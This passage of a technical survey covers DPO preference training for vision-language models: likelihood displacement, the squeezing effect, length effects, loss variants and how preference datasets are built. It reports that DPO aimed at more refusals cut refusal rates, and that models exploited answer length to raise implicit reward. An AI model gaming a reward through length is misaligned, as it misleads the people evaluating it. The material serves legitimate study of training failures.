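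Suppose, for illustration, that token vectors have two components, one for agreement and one for emphasis. The difference between "No" and "Never" below is (0.2, −0.5). If $h$ moves by five times that amount, the scores and probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1.0, 0) | −1.00 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
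| Never (dispreferred) | (−1.2, 0.5) | −2.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1.0, 0) | +1.00 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards agreement. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up, so it does not necessarily fall.

### Measuring how similar two answers are

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. It adds up the hidden embeddings along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum:

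$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x, y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x, y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x, y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{x, y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

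The researchers tested this on two public sets of text preferences. They ranked the pairs by score, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On the first set, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

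High-scoring pairs often had a dispreferred answer that was longer than the preferred one. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with each other, so a longer dispreferred answer adds more positive inner products to the first term of the score. The length-normalised score corrects for this by dividing the first term by $|y^+||y^-|$ and the second by $|y^+|^2$.

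In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make models refuse harmful requests more often, and the models refused less often. The models already refused most such requests before training. The researchers sampled two answers to each request and labelled refusals as preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The answers in these pairs were therefore similar in meaning, like "No" and "Never", and the probability they lost went to answers that complied.

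Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates further. The authors think displacement may often be benign on general benchmarks, because DPO has improved many models on them.

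### Answers that differ in one object word

Many preference pairs for vision-language models differ in a single wrong detail. For example, the preferred answer might be "The bus is red and stands by the kerb", and the rejected answer the same sentence with "blue". The words before the colour have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the margin and don't affect the update. The words after it don't cancel, because their probabilities depend on which colour came before. The update makes "and stands by the kerb" more probable after "red" and less probable after "blue". If the model represents these two contexts in nearly the same way, the two effects work against each other.

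*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why displacement is especially harmful for vision-language models. According to the paper, penalising the wrong answer also suppresses the correct words it shares with the right one, and the model falls back on what usually appears in text. The CHES score gives some support to the claim about shared words. When the summed embeddings of the two answers are nearly equal, the score is close to zero, which is about as high as it can be for sums with the same norm. But Razin and colleagues found that similar wording alone did not predict displacement, which depends on how the model represents the answers. They didn't test answers about images.

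Filtering out similar pairs would also remove useful examples here, since a pair that differs only in the colour shows exactly which word was wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* similarly suggests that, in text, such pairs may still hold useful information, even if a loss based on the margin extracts it poorly.

### Where the lost probability goes

In longer answers, another mechanism can move probability to words that appear in neither answer. After the two answers diverge, the dispreferred one contains positions where only the downward push applies. At such a position, a step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $j$ changes the scores $s$ as follows:

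$$\Delta s_j = -\eta(1 - \pi_j), \qquad \Delta s_i = \eta\, \pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i.$$

The tokens that were already most probable therefore gain the most. Suppose that after "The bus stands by a", the model gives "kerb" a probability of 0.60, "shop" 0.20, "tree" 0.19 and "fountain" 0.01, and that the dispreferred answer contains "fountain". With $\eta = 1$, "kerb" rises to 0.70, while "shop" falls to 0.16, "tree" to 0.15 and "fountain" to 0.002. "Fountain" loses less than 0.01, but "kerb" gains about 0.10, mostly from "shop" and "tree", which were also reasonable words.

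Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in ordinary logistic regression, so it isn't specific to DPO or to language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links it to repetitive text, because a model that puts more and more probability on common tokens can end up repeating them. That work reduces the effect by first fine-tuning the model on both answers, so that the dispreferred one is less improbable when DPO starts.

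*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurements on a vision-language model. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than most in this literature, on 10,000 image captions and tracked its token probabilities on 1,000 others. After standard DPO, the total variation distance from the starting model was typically around 0.45, meaning that about 45% of the probability had moved to different tokens. The model's wording became less varied, with the most probable token often having more than 80% of the probability. The model also became more overconfident, and its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 in one reported comparison.

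### Displacement in models that see images

Direct measurements of the preferred answer's probability are rarer, and their results conflict. *MDPO* (Wang et al., 2024) reported that this probability often falls when DPO trains a vision-language model. *LeanPO* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) found the same in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which answers questions about videos. The preferred and rejected answers both lost probability, and the preferred answer's implicit reward declined sharply. The fall was steeper than in a text-only Llama model, which *LeanPO* attributes to the complexity and redundancy of video. But the two runs used different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of video.

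Huang and colleagues tracked the rewards for InternVL3, an open image model with 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, during a DPO run on about 320,000 pairs. The preferred answers' reward rose at first, fell after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the dispreferred answers' reward ended near −25. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward of +2 means a log-ratio of +20, so the preferred answers were still much more probable than under the reference model. Huang and colleagues describe this pattern as likelihood displacement, but the decline reversed only part of the preferred answers' earlier gain.

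This also counts against an argument that the fall is unavoidable, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises. For answers drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

So the reference model's own answers must lose log-probability on average once the policy changes. But preferred answers are either selected from these or taken from another source, so they can gain log-probability while the average falls. On the bus question, the probability of "red" rose from 0.20 to 0.30 while the average log-ratio was −0.18.

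### Margins without a limit

With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never completely stops increasing the margin. At a margin of 5, a pair still has a weight of 0.0067. If the label were only 90% certain, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, and training would reduce larger margins.

DPO can increase the margin without limit only by lowering the dispreferred answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit. The preferred answer's log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a description that starts at −40 can gain at most 40, which adds 4 to the margin when $\beta = 0.1$. In Huang and colleagues' run, the dispreferred answers contributed about 25 of the final margin of 27. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which DPO tends to send the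 probabilities of both answers towards zero, and looks for losses that avoid this by replacing the KL penalty with other measures of distance.

### Answer length

The length of an answer affects its reward because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(m,q,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, making every token 10% more probable raises the reward by 0.19 for a 20-token answer and by 1.9 for a 200-token answer. When preferred answers are usually longer than dispreferred ones, training can easily increase the margin through small changes to many tokens, and the model can learn to write longer answers. RLHF doesn't have this built-in dependence on length because its reward model gives each answer a single score. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization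 via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) removes the dependence from DPO by sampling the same number of tokens from both answers.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park and Ermon (2024) were the first to study length exploitation in DPO, using text-only summarisation and dialogue. They found that the trained models exploited length heavily, and that penalising length improved win rates by up to 20% in comparisons that controlled for length.

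Preference training can make a vision-language model's answers longer or shorter. DPO made Janus-Pro-7B's answers 2.2 words longer on average, according to *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026). Longer answers also scored higher on the paper's question-answering measure, so length accounts for some of the apparent improvement.

Shorter captions, which have less room for errors, don't fully explain lower hallucination rates. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on three sets of pairs. Only one set shortened the captions, by 7%, but the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell with all three, from 8.3% to between 7.3% and 8.2%. The smallest fall, to 8.2%, came from pairs with random labels.

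A model can also write as much as before but name fewer things. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B after preference training. Their captions averaged 75 to 93 words, compared with 90 for the original model, but named 2.1 to 2.8 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Object coverage fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. In three versions, most of the missing objects were ones the original model mentioned late in its captions.

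Lee then made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of the token that ends an answer. At equal coverage, this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in CHAIR<sub>i</sub> for those three versions. Cutting the captions to equal length reproduced at most 22%, so controlling only for word count misses most of the effect. When Lee made the three trained models write longer captions, at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated kinds of object the caption had already named.

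### Ways to protect the preferred answer

The simplest remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q).$$

The extra term always pushes the preferred answer's probability up, however large the margin is. It also brings back a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, because the model keeps learning to copy the preferred answer even after it has learned to rank it above the rejected one.

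Wang and colleagues' *MDPO* instead adds a reward anchor, a term that pushes the preferred answer's implicit reward above a fixed value $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid m,q)} - \delta\right).$$

The reasoning is that preferred answers are usually good, so the policy shouldn't make them less probable just to widen the margin. The default is $\delta = 0$, which corresponds to the answer's probability under the reference model. The penalty weakens as the reward rises past $\delta$, but the reward can still end up below that value. Developers can also anchor the dispreferred answer by pushing its reward below a fixed value. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same term, again with $\delta = 0$, for a model that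 answers questions about sound.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the dispreferred answer. They multiply its reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid m,q)} - f \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid m,q)}\right).$$

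The change in the preferred answer's log-probability is then proportional to $\|g^+\|^2 - f\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$, so a smaller $f$ increases it whenever the inner product is positive. In their text data, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. But a smaller $f$ also reduces the margin, and the model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

The bus question shows how the remedies differ. The table gives the loss for the two trained policies, with $\beta = 0.1$.

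| Loss | "red" 0.30, "blue" 0.15 | "red" 0.10, "blue" 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.626 | **0.585** |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | 0.638 | **0.618** |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | **0.649** | 0.654 |
| DPO plus anchor, $\delta = 0$ | **1.299** | 1.313 |
| DPO plus supervised term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | **0.747** | 0.815 |

Bold marks the policy with the lower loss. Under DPO, this is the policy that halved the probability of "red". The anchor and the supervised term each give the other policy the lower loss, but DPO-Shift does so only when $f$ is fairly small.

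Yang and colleagues got better results with $f$ close to 1. On MT-Bench, a test of text conversation, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. Even a small change to $f$ greatly affected the probability of the preferred answers. With $f = 0.95$, perplexity on preferred answers from the test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability was about 0.22 instead of 0.05. But the MT-Bench score with $f = 0.95$ was 6.44, slightly lower than DPO's, so making the preferred answers more probable didn't by itself produce a better model.

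For vision-language models, two related methods adjust the factor during training. Zhang and colleagues shrink it for dispreferred answers that are already improbable, which targets the squeezing effect. In their captioning test, this kept the most probable token at around 50% to 60% and calibration error at 0.08 to 0.10. Huang and colleagues shrink the factor after the margin passes a target proportional to the combined length of the two answers:

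$$f = \frac{\hat r_\theta(y^+) - 0.1\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{\hat r_\theta(y^-)}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1.}$$

Rewards of +2 and −25 give a margin of 27. If the combined length is 200 tokens, the target is 20 and $f$ is 0.72. If the combined length is 300 tokens, the target is 30, which is above the margin, so $f$ stays at 1 as in ordinary DPO.

In their InternVL3 run, the preferred answers' reward stayed near +10 instead of falling to +2, and the margin between preferred and rejected answers was slightly larger than DPO's. DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score from 88.5 to 86.9, while their method raised it to 89.2. This fits their view that displacement harms the model's use of the image. But the method also changes how strongly training affects long and short answers, so the higher score may have more than one cause.

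## How preference pairs are made

All of these losses take the preference pairs as given. The derivation of DPO assumes that people chose between the two answers. In most datasets for vision-language models, an AI model made the choice, or someone built one answer to be worse than the other.

### People compare or correct answers

The LLaVA-RLHF dataset consists of 10,000 comparisons that Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers to make. The team took the conversations from data held out of supervised fine-tuning and sampled two answers from the model at a temperature of 0.7, which left enough randomness for the answers to differ. Humans contributed a single choice between the two answers in each pair.

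That choice can be hard to make. Yu and colleagues point out that long answers often have different strengths and errors, so annotators disagree about which is better. Even a clear choice doesn't reveal what the right answer would have been. They split the difference between two answers into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as naming the right colour. $Y_s$ is any shallow feature that happens to go with the preferred answers, such as a favourite word, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. The model can learn the shallow feature instead of the behaviour, and random variation means it needs more pairs to learn anything.

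For RLHF-V, annotators corrected answers instead of ranking them. They rewrote only the false passages in 1,400 answers from Muffin, another open vision-language model. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the dispreferred one. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes such as colour, and 5.3% actions. A later release has 5,700 pairs and draws on more models.

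Correcting a model's response is slow because the annotator has to find every error and know what should replace it. The resulting pairs also can't favor a fuller answer, because the annotator changes what the model wrote without adding what it left out. Yu and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives the corrected words extra weight.

### A judge model ranks answers from many models

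*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaced human annotators with GPT-4V. *Silkie* (2023) introduced the dataset with 80,000 instructions. The 2024 version has 82,400, which yield 399,400 pairs.

At least four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answer each instruction. GPT-4V receives the image, the instruction and the answers, and rates each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. For any two answers, the one with the higher average rating becomes the preferred one, and tied pairs are discarded. This process cost about $0.004 per instruction, compared with about $0.30 for each human comparison collected by Sun and colleagues.

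Averaging the scores for different criteria can favour the less accurate answer. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first has the higher average, 4.33 against 4.00, so DPO trains the model to prefer it even though it contains more hallucination.

To check the labels, Li and colleagues had people judge 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4V agreed with them 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. So GPT-4V was about as good as a second annotator, but a different person might have reversed roughly a quarter of the labels. GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models it rated, and it gave its own answers an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next model. Some of that lead is surely real, because GPT-4V was the strongest model in the pool, but the ratings can't show how much. The paper also warns that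 GPT-4V may favour wordy, inaccurate answers.

The ratings reflect more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V's own answers. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on their labels and, separately, on two simple substitutes, then tested it on the perception part of MME, a broad benchmark for vision-language models. The model scored 1,439 before this training and 1,540 after training on the real labels. It scored only 1,334 when the longest answer was always labeled as preferred, and 1,210 when GPT-4V's answer always was. In the last case, the model tended to write detailed replies even when the question required a fixed format.

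### Writing errors in and taking them out

Another approach makes a worse copy of a good answer. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, call their version POVID. They took 17,000 questions and answers from LLaVA's fine-tuning data, used the original answers as the preferred ones, and had GPT-4V add plausible mistakes to create the rejected ones. For descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear in such scenes, changed the relationships between objects, or altered attributes. For reasoning questions, it corrupted the reasoning and, where necessary, the conclusion.

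One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board, and GPT-4V added fishing poles to the corrupted answer. Another shows a person beside a lake at sunset, and the question was whether anyone was standing next to water. The corrupted answer said no and placed the person in a snowy field.

Nobody has to judge these pairs if the original answer is right. But text-only GPT-4 wrote the original answers from captions and object positions, and Sun and colleagues found that some of them don't match the images. A POVID pair built on one of these answers labels one hallucination as better than another. GPT-4V also writes the inserted errors to resemble typical mistakes, but the trained model may not make those mistakes.

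In HA-DPO, introduced in *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), a vision-language model describes an image and GPT-4 corrects the hallucinations. The corrected description is the preferred answer, and the original is the dispreferred one. DPO could have learned to prefer GPT-4's style instead of learning the facts, so GPT-4 rewrites both answers in the same style. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) argues that neither answer then resembles what the model would write.

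An experiment by Amirloo and colleagues suggests that such cues are a real danger. They trained reward models on different datasets and measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score on pairs it hadn't seen. These are the results for reward models built on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Trained on | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
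| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

The reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V did much worse on each other's data than the 50% expected from guessing. The edited text is the dispreferred answer in POVID but the preferred one in RLHF-V. Amirloo and colleagues hypothesise that the reward models learned to recognise edited text instead of hallucination, which would produce this pattern. They tested separate reward models, but DPO learns from the same pairs and could pick up the same cue.

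### One question, three pairs

Suppose a photograph shows a red bus at a kerb with two people waiting, and the question is "What is happening here?" The model gives two answers: "A blue bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting" and "A red bus is at the kerb and three people are waiting."

| Method | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person ranks the two answers | A **red** bus is at the kerb and **three** people are waiting. | A **blue** bus is at the kerb and **two** people are waiting. |
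| A person corrects the first answer | A **red** bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting. | A **blue** bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting. |
| GPT-4V writes an error into a stored answer | A red bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting. | A red bus is at the kerb and two people are waiting **with suitcases**. |

With ranking, the annotator has to decide which error is worse, and the preferred answer contains a false statement either way. In this example, training on the ranked pair teaches the model the right colour and the wrong number. The corrected pair targets only the colour, so correcting the second answer's mistake takes another pair. The inserted suitcases are plausible at a bus stop, but this model never mentioned any, and the pair doesn't address the errors the model did make.

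### Scoring captions by their similarity to the image

CLIP, the source of LLaVA's image encoder, also has a text encoder. CLIP was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, so comparing the two vectors takes little compute and indicates how well a caption fits an image. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison in place of a judge model.

Small vision-language models first wrote captions for images from their own fine-tuning data, using five prompts. A program discarded captions with a CLIP similarity score below about 28, along with long captions, which CLIP handles less well. For each image, it then kept the pair of captions with the largest score difference, considering only pairs of similar length whose scores differed by more than about 2. In one pair, the preferred caption describes a man in an orange shirt kicking a football, and the dispreferred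 one describes a group of people kicking it.

The dataset has 750,000 pairs, including 50,000 questions with a right and a wrong answer. A text-only language model wrote these questions and answers from the captions, so an error in a caption could end up in the answer marked right. The program filtered the questions by turning each one and its right answer into a caption and scoring that caption.

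Ouali and colleagues also tested how well CLIP detects errors. GPT-4 wrote three false versions of each of 1,000 captions, and the researchers kept the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 assigned a higher probability than the true one. CLIP ranked the true caption higher in 83% of these cases when the error was an added object. Its accuracy was as low as 59% for wrong attributes and relations, so many pairs about such details could be mislabeled.

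The choice of scorer also affects the trained model. The smallest model trained in the paper had an AMBER score of 81.4 before DPO. DPO raised the score to 85.3 with the paper's preferred version of CLIP as the scorer, but lowered it to 79.8 with a smaller, older version.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLIP-DPO cut AMBER's CHAIR from 7.8% to 3.7%, while object coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.8%. HA-DPO only reduced CHAIR to 7.2%, and coverage dropped to 33.6%. HA-DPO's dataset is far smaller, at about 4,400 samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each team made its pairs. CLIP-DPO also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 62.0% to 59.3% on GQA and from 58.2% to 56.4% on TextVQA.

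### Rubrics and synthetic images

Two methods from 2026 have the model write both answers itself and give the judge more to work with. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, use a separate checklist for every image and question. They collected questions on which four vision-language models disagreed, and had leading AI models write a rubric for each. Each criterion has a reference answer and a weight $w_k$ from 1 to 3, and is either essential or additional. A judge model gives the answer a score $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, taking the median of three attempts. The total is

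$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

For the bus photograph, the rubric might require a red bus (essential, weight 3) and two people (essential, weight 2), and also include the kerb (additional, weight 1). The answer with the blue bus scores 3, and the one with three people scores 4. The second answer scores higher but can't be preferred, because a preferred answer must meet every essential criterion. The model would have to produce a fully correct answer, which would score 6. The dispreferred answer must have a definite flaw, and the two totals must differ by a minimum amount.

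The rubrics raised the accuracy of the judge, the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, from 71.7% to 74.8% across five benchmarks of preference judgements, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%.

Yu, Hong and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-VL-30B and compared two ways of choosing preference pairs. The original model averaged 81.1% accuracy on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning. Training on pairs chosen by whether the final answer was correct lowered this to 75.8%, while training on pairs chosen by rubric raised it to 82.7%, a gain of only 1.6 points. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning or a misread image, which may be why choosing by correctness lowered accuracy.

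Vision-driven synthesis, from Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, gives the model a hint about what is in the image:

1. The model writes several captions of the original image.
2. An image generator turns each caption into a new picture.
3. A judge model compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they share. It combines these lists into one hint.
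4. The model describes the original image eight times with the help of the hint.
5. The judge picks the description that fits the image best and the one that fits it worst.

DPO then trains the model on that pair with only the original image and question, so the model must learn to answer without the hint. The reasoning is that a hallucinated object is unlikely to appear in both the original and the new pictures.

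Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the hint. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an average of hallucination rates from Object HalBench and AMBER fell from 25.2 to 7.1 without the hint and to 3.7 with it. Hints from cropped or partly masked copies of the original image gave about 4.8, so the image generator adds only a little. The gains are much smaller on newer models, with the average falling from 9.5 to 8.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7 to 6.8 on InternVL3.5-8B.

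Nam and Jeong found that two other judge models agreed with theirs on 98.4% and 95.8% of the choices. This shows that the choice of judge matters little, but AI judges may make the same mistakes, and the figures don't measure agreement with people.

### How much of the preference is human

| Dataset or method | Size | Source of the two answers | Who or what sets the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
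| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 pairs | the trained model | crowdworkers |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 pairs, later 5,700 | a model, with human corrections | annotators |
| VLFeedback | 82,400 instructions | twelve models | GPT-4V |
| POVID | 17,000 pairs | GPT-4, with errors from GPT-4V | GPT-4V's edits |
| HA-DPO | about 4,400 samples | a model, with GPT-4's rewriting | GPT-4's corrections |
| CLIP-DPO | 750,000 pairs | small vision-language models and a language model | CLIP and the language model |
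| Rubric scoring | 300,000 questions with rubrics | the trained model | a judge model with AI-written rubrics |
| Vision-driven synthesis | eight descriptions per image | the trained model | a judge model |

Amirloo and colleagues list five public datasets from 2023 and 2024. People labelled two of them, which have 15,700 entries in total. AI labelled the other three, which have 160,000 entries, or about 91% of the total. AI's share is higher when counted in preference pairs, because each instruction in VLFeedback, one of the AI-labelled datasets, yields several pairs.

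Even the human-labelled datasets contain AI-written material. GPT-4 wrote the conversations that Sun and colleagues used, and some of the prompts in RLHF-V. Larger human-labelled datasets, such as MM-RLHF, came later.

### Three datasets on the same model

Most papers introduce a dataset together with a new loss or a different base model, so their results don't show which pairs work best. Amirloo and colleagues removed most of these differences by training LLaVA 1.6-7B with ordinary DPO on three of the datasets, first at full size and then with 5,000 random pairs from each.

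| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench (with image) | LLaVA-Bench | TextVQA | GQA | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 64.85 | 64.23 | 68.13 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 62.93 | 62.54 | 66.67 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 64.56 | 64.12 | 73.48 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.75 | 62.89 | 64.26 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 65.06 | 64.09 | 68.03 |
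| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 64.90 | 64.34 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.85 | 63.35 | 64.68 |

Higher is better in every column. The MMHal-Bench column uses Apple's version, in which the judge also receives the image. The original text-only judge sometimes marked true details as hallucinations because its list of the image's contents didn't include them.

Training on the full VLFeedback set made the model's free-text answers much more helpful, as judged by GPT-4, but made it worse at short factual questions. LLaVA-Bench rose by almost 10 points, while POPE fell by 4.6, TextVQA by 1.9 and GQA by 1.7. Training on 5,000 pairs instead avoided nearly all of the loss but also lost most of the gain. The LLaVA-Bench result should be read with some caution because the benchmark's judge is from the same family as the model that labelled VLFeedback.

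On free-text answers, RLHF-V gave the best hallucination ratings on MMHal-Bench, but the LLaVA-Bench score fell by about 9 to 10 points and the model mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. POVID raised both the POPE score and object coverage, and changed the LLaVA-Bench score only slightly.

Li and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained Qwen-VL-Chat on 1,400 pairs each from RLHF-V and VLFeedback. Training on the RLHF-V pairs reduced hallucination but lowered scores on broader tests of reasoning and knowledge. The VLFeedback pairs improved perception and broader skills but left hallucination about the same.

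Small differences in the table mean little, because the two RLHF-V runs used nearly the same data but scored 1.5 points apart on LLaVA-Bench. Amirloo and colleagues also reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the official answer was incorrect or debatable in up to 20 of them.

### Why small differences within a pair can help

The answers in a VLFeedback pair often come from different models, so they differ in style, length and content as well as accuracy. To see whether this matters, Amirloo and colleagues kept VLFeedback's preferred answers and replaced each dispreferred answer with a copy of the preferred one to which GPT-4 had added realistic errors. They also varied the source of the preferred answers. Every run in this table used 5,000 pairs. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning.

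| Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | POPE | MMHal-Bench (with image) | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| various models | lower-ranked answer | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| various models | copy with errors | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| GPT-4V | copy with errors | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | copy with errors | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

The last two rows also used only questions from LLaVA's fine-tuning data.

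Replacing the lower-ranked answers raised the MMHal-Bench rating from 3.00 to 3.33, and Amirloo and colleagues conclude that subtle differences between paired answers can significantly reduce hallucination. This is probably because the false words account for most of what DPO can learn from when two answers share most of their text. But the POPE score fell slightly, and the MM-Vet score fell by more than 5 points.

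The study's strongest figures compare the last row with the full VLFeedback set, which had a POPE score of only 81.84. That comparison also changes the number of pairs, the questions and the source of the preferred answers, so the small differences between answers can't explain all of the improvement. Very similar answers may also make likelihood displacement more likely, but the study reports only benchmark scores, not the probabilities of the answers.

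Preferred answers from LLaVA-1.5 worked at least as well as those from GPT-4V, even though LLaVA-1.5 is generally weaker than the model being trained. However, the LLaVA-1.5 answers used were only those that GPT-4V had ranked best among the answers to the same question.

### Dispreferred answers from a model that can't see the image

A model without access to the image has to guess from what usually appears in text, so its answers contain its own typical hallucinations. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, used this to make 10,000 pairs without any labels. The model writes the dispreferred answer with no image at all. For the preferred answer, it sees the image, and the method strengthens the image's influence on each token:

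$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t}) + (e^{\lambda t} - 1)\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid m,q,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q,y_{<t})}.$$

The fraction is large for words that the image makes more probable. The image's influence tends to fade as an answer gets longer, so the fraction's weight grows with $t$, from 0.22 at the tenth token to 6.4 at the hundredth when $\lambda = 0.02$. The method skips this correction when the model is already confident about the next token, to protect ordinary words such as prepositions. A description written entirely without the image would have little in common with the preferred one, so both begin from a first sentence written with the image.

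In its second training stage, Zhou and colleagues' POVID adds noise to the image instead of removing the image. The model predicts each token of the dispreferred answer from the noisy image and the preceding words of the preferred answer. After "a knife and", for example, moderate noise makes "fork" more probable than the correct "plate", while too much noise makes "pixel" the most probable word. Amirloo and colleagues found that choosing each token separately also produced nonsense, such as object names with only one part changed.

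Their own method, bias-driven hallucination sampling, hides most of the image tokens and has the model rewrite the ends of sentences:

1. Hide each image token with a probability of 99%, so that about one in a hundred remains visible.
2. Cut each sentence of the preferred answer at a random point. "Two people are waiting by the bus" might become "Two people are".
3. Have the model finish the sentence, perhaps with "sitting on a bench". The earlier sentences in its context are always the originals, so errors don't build up.
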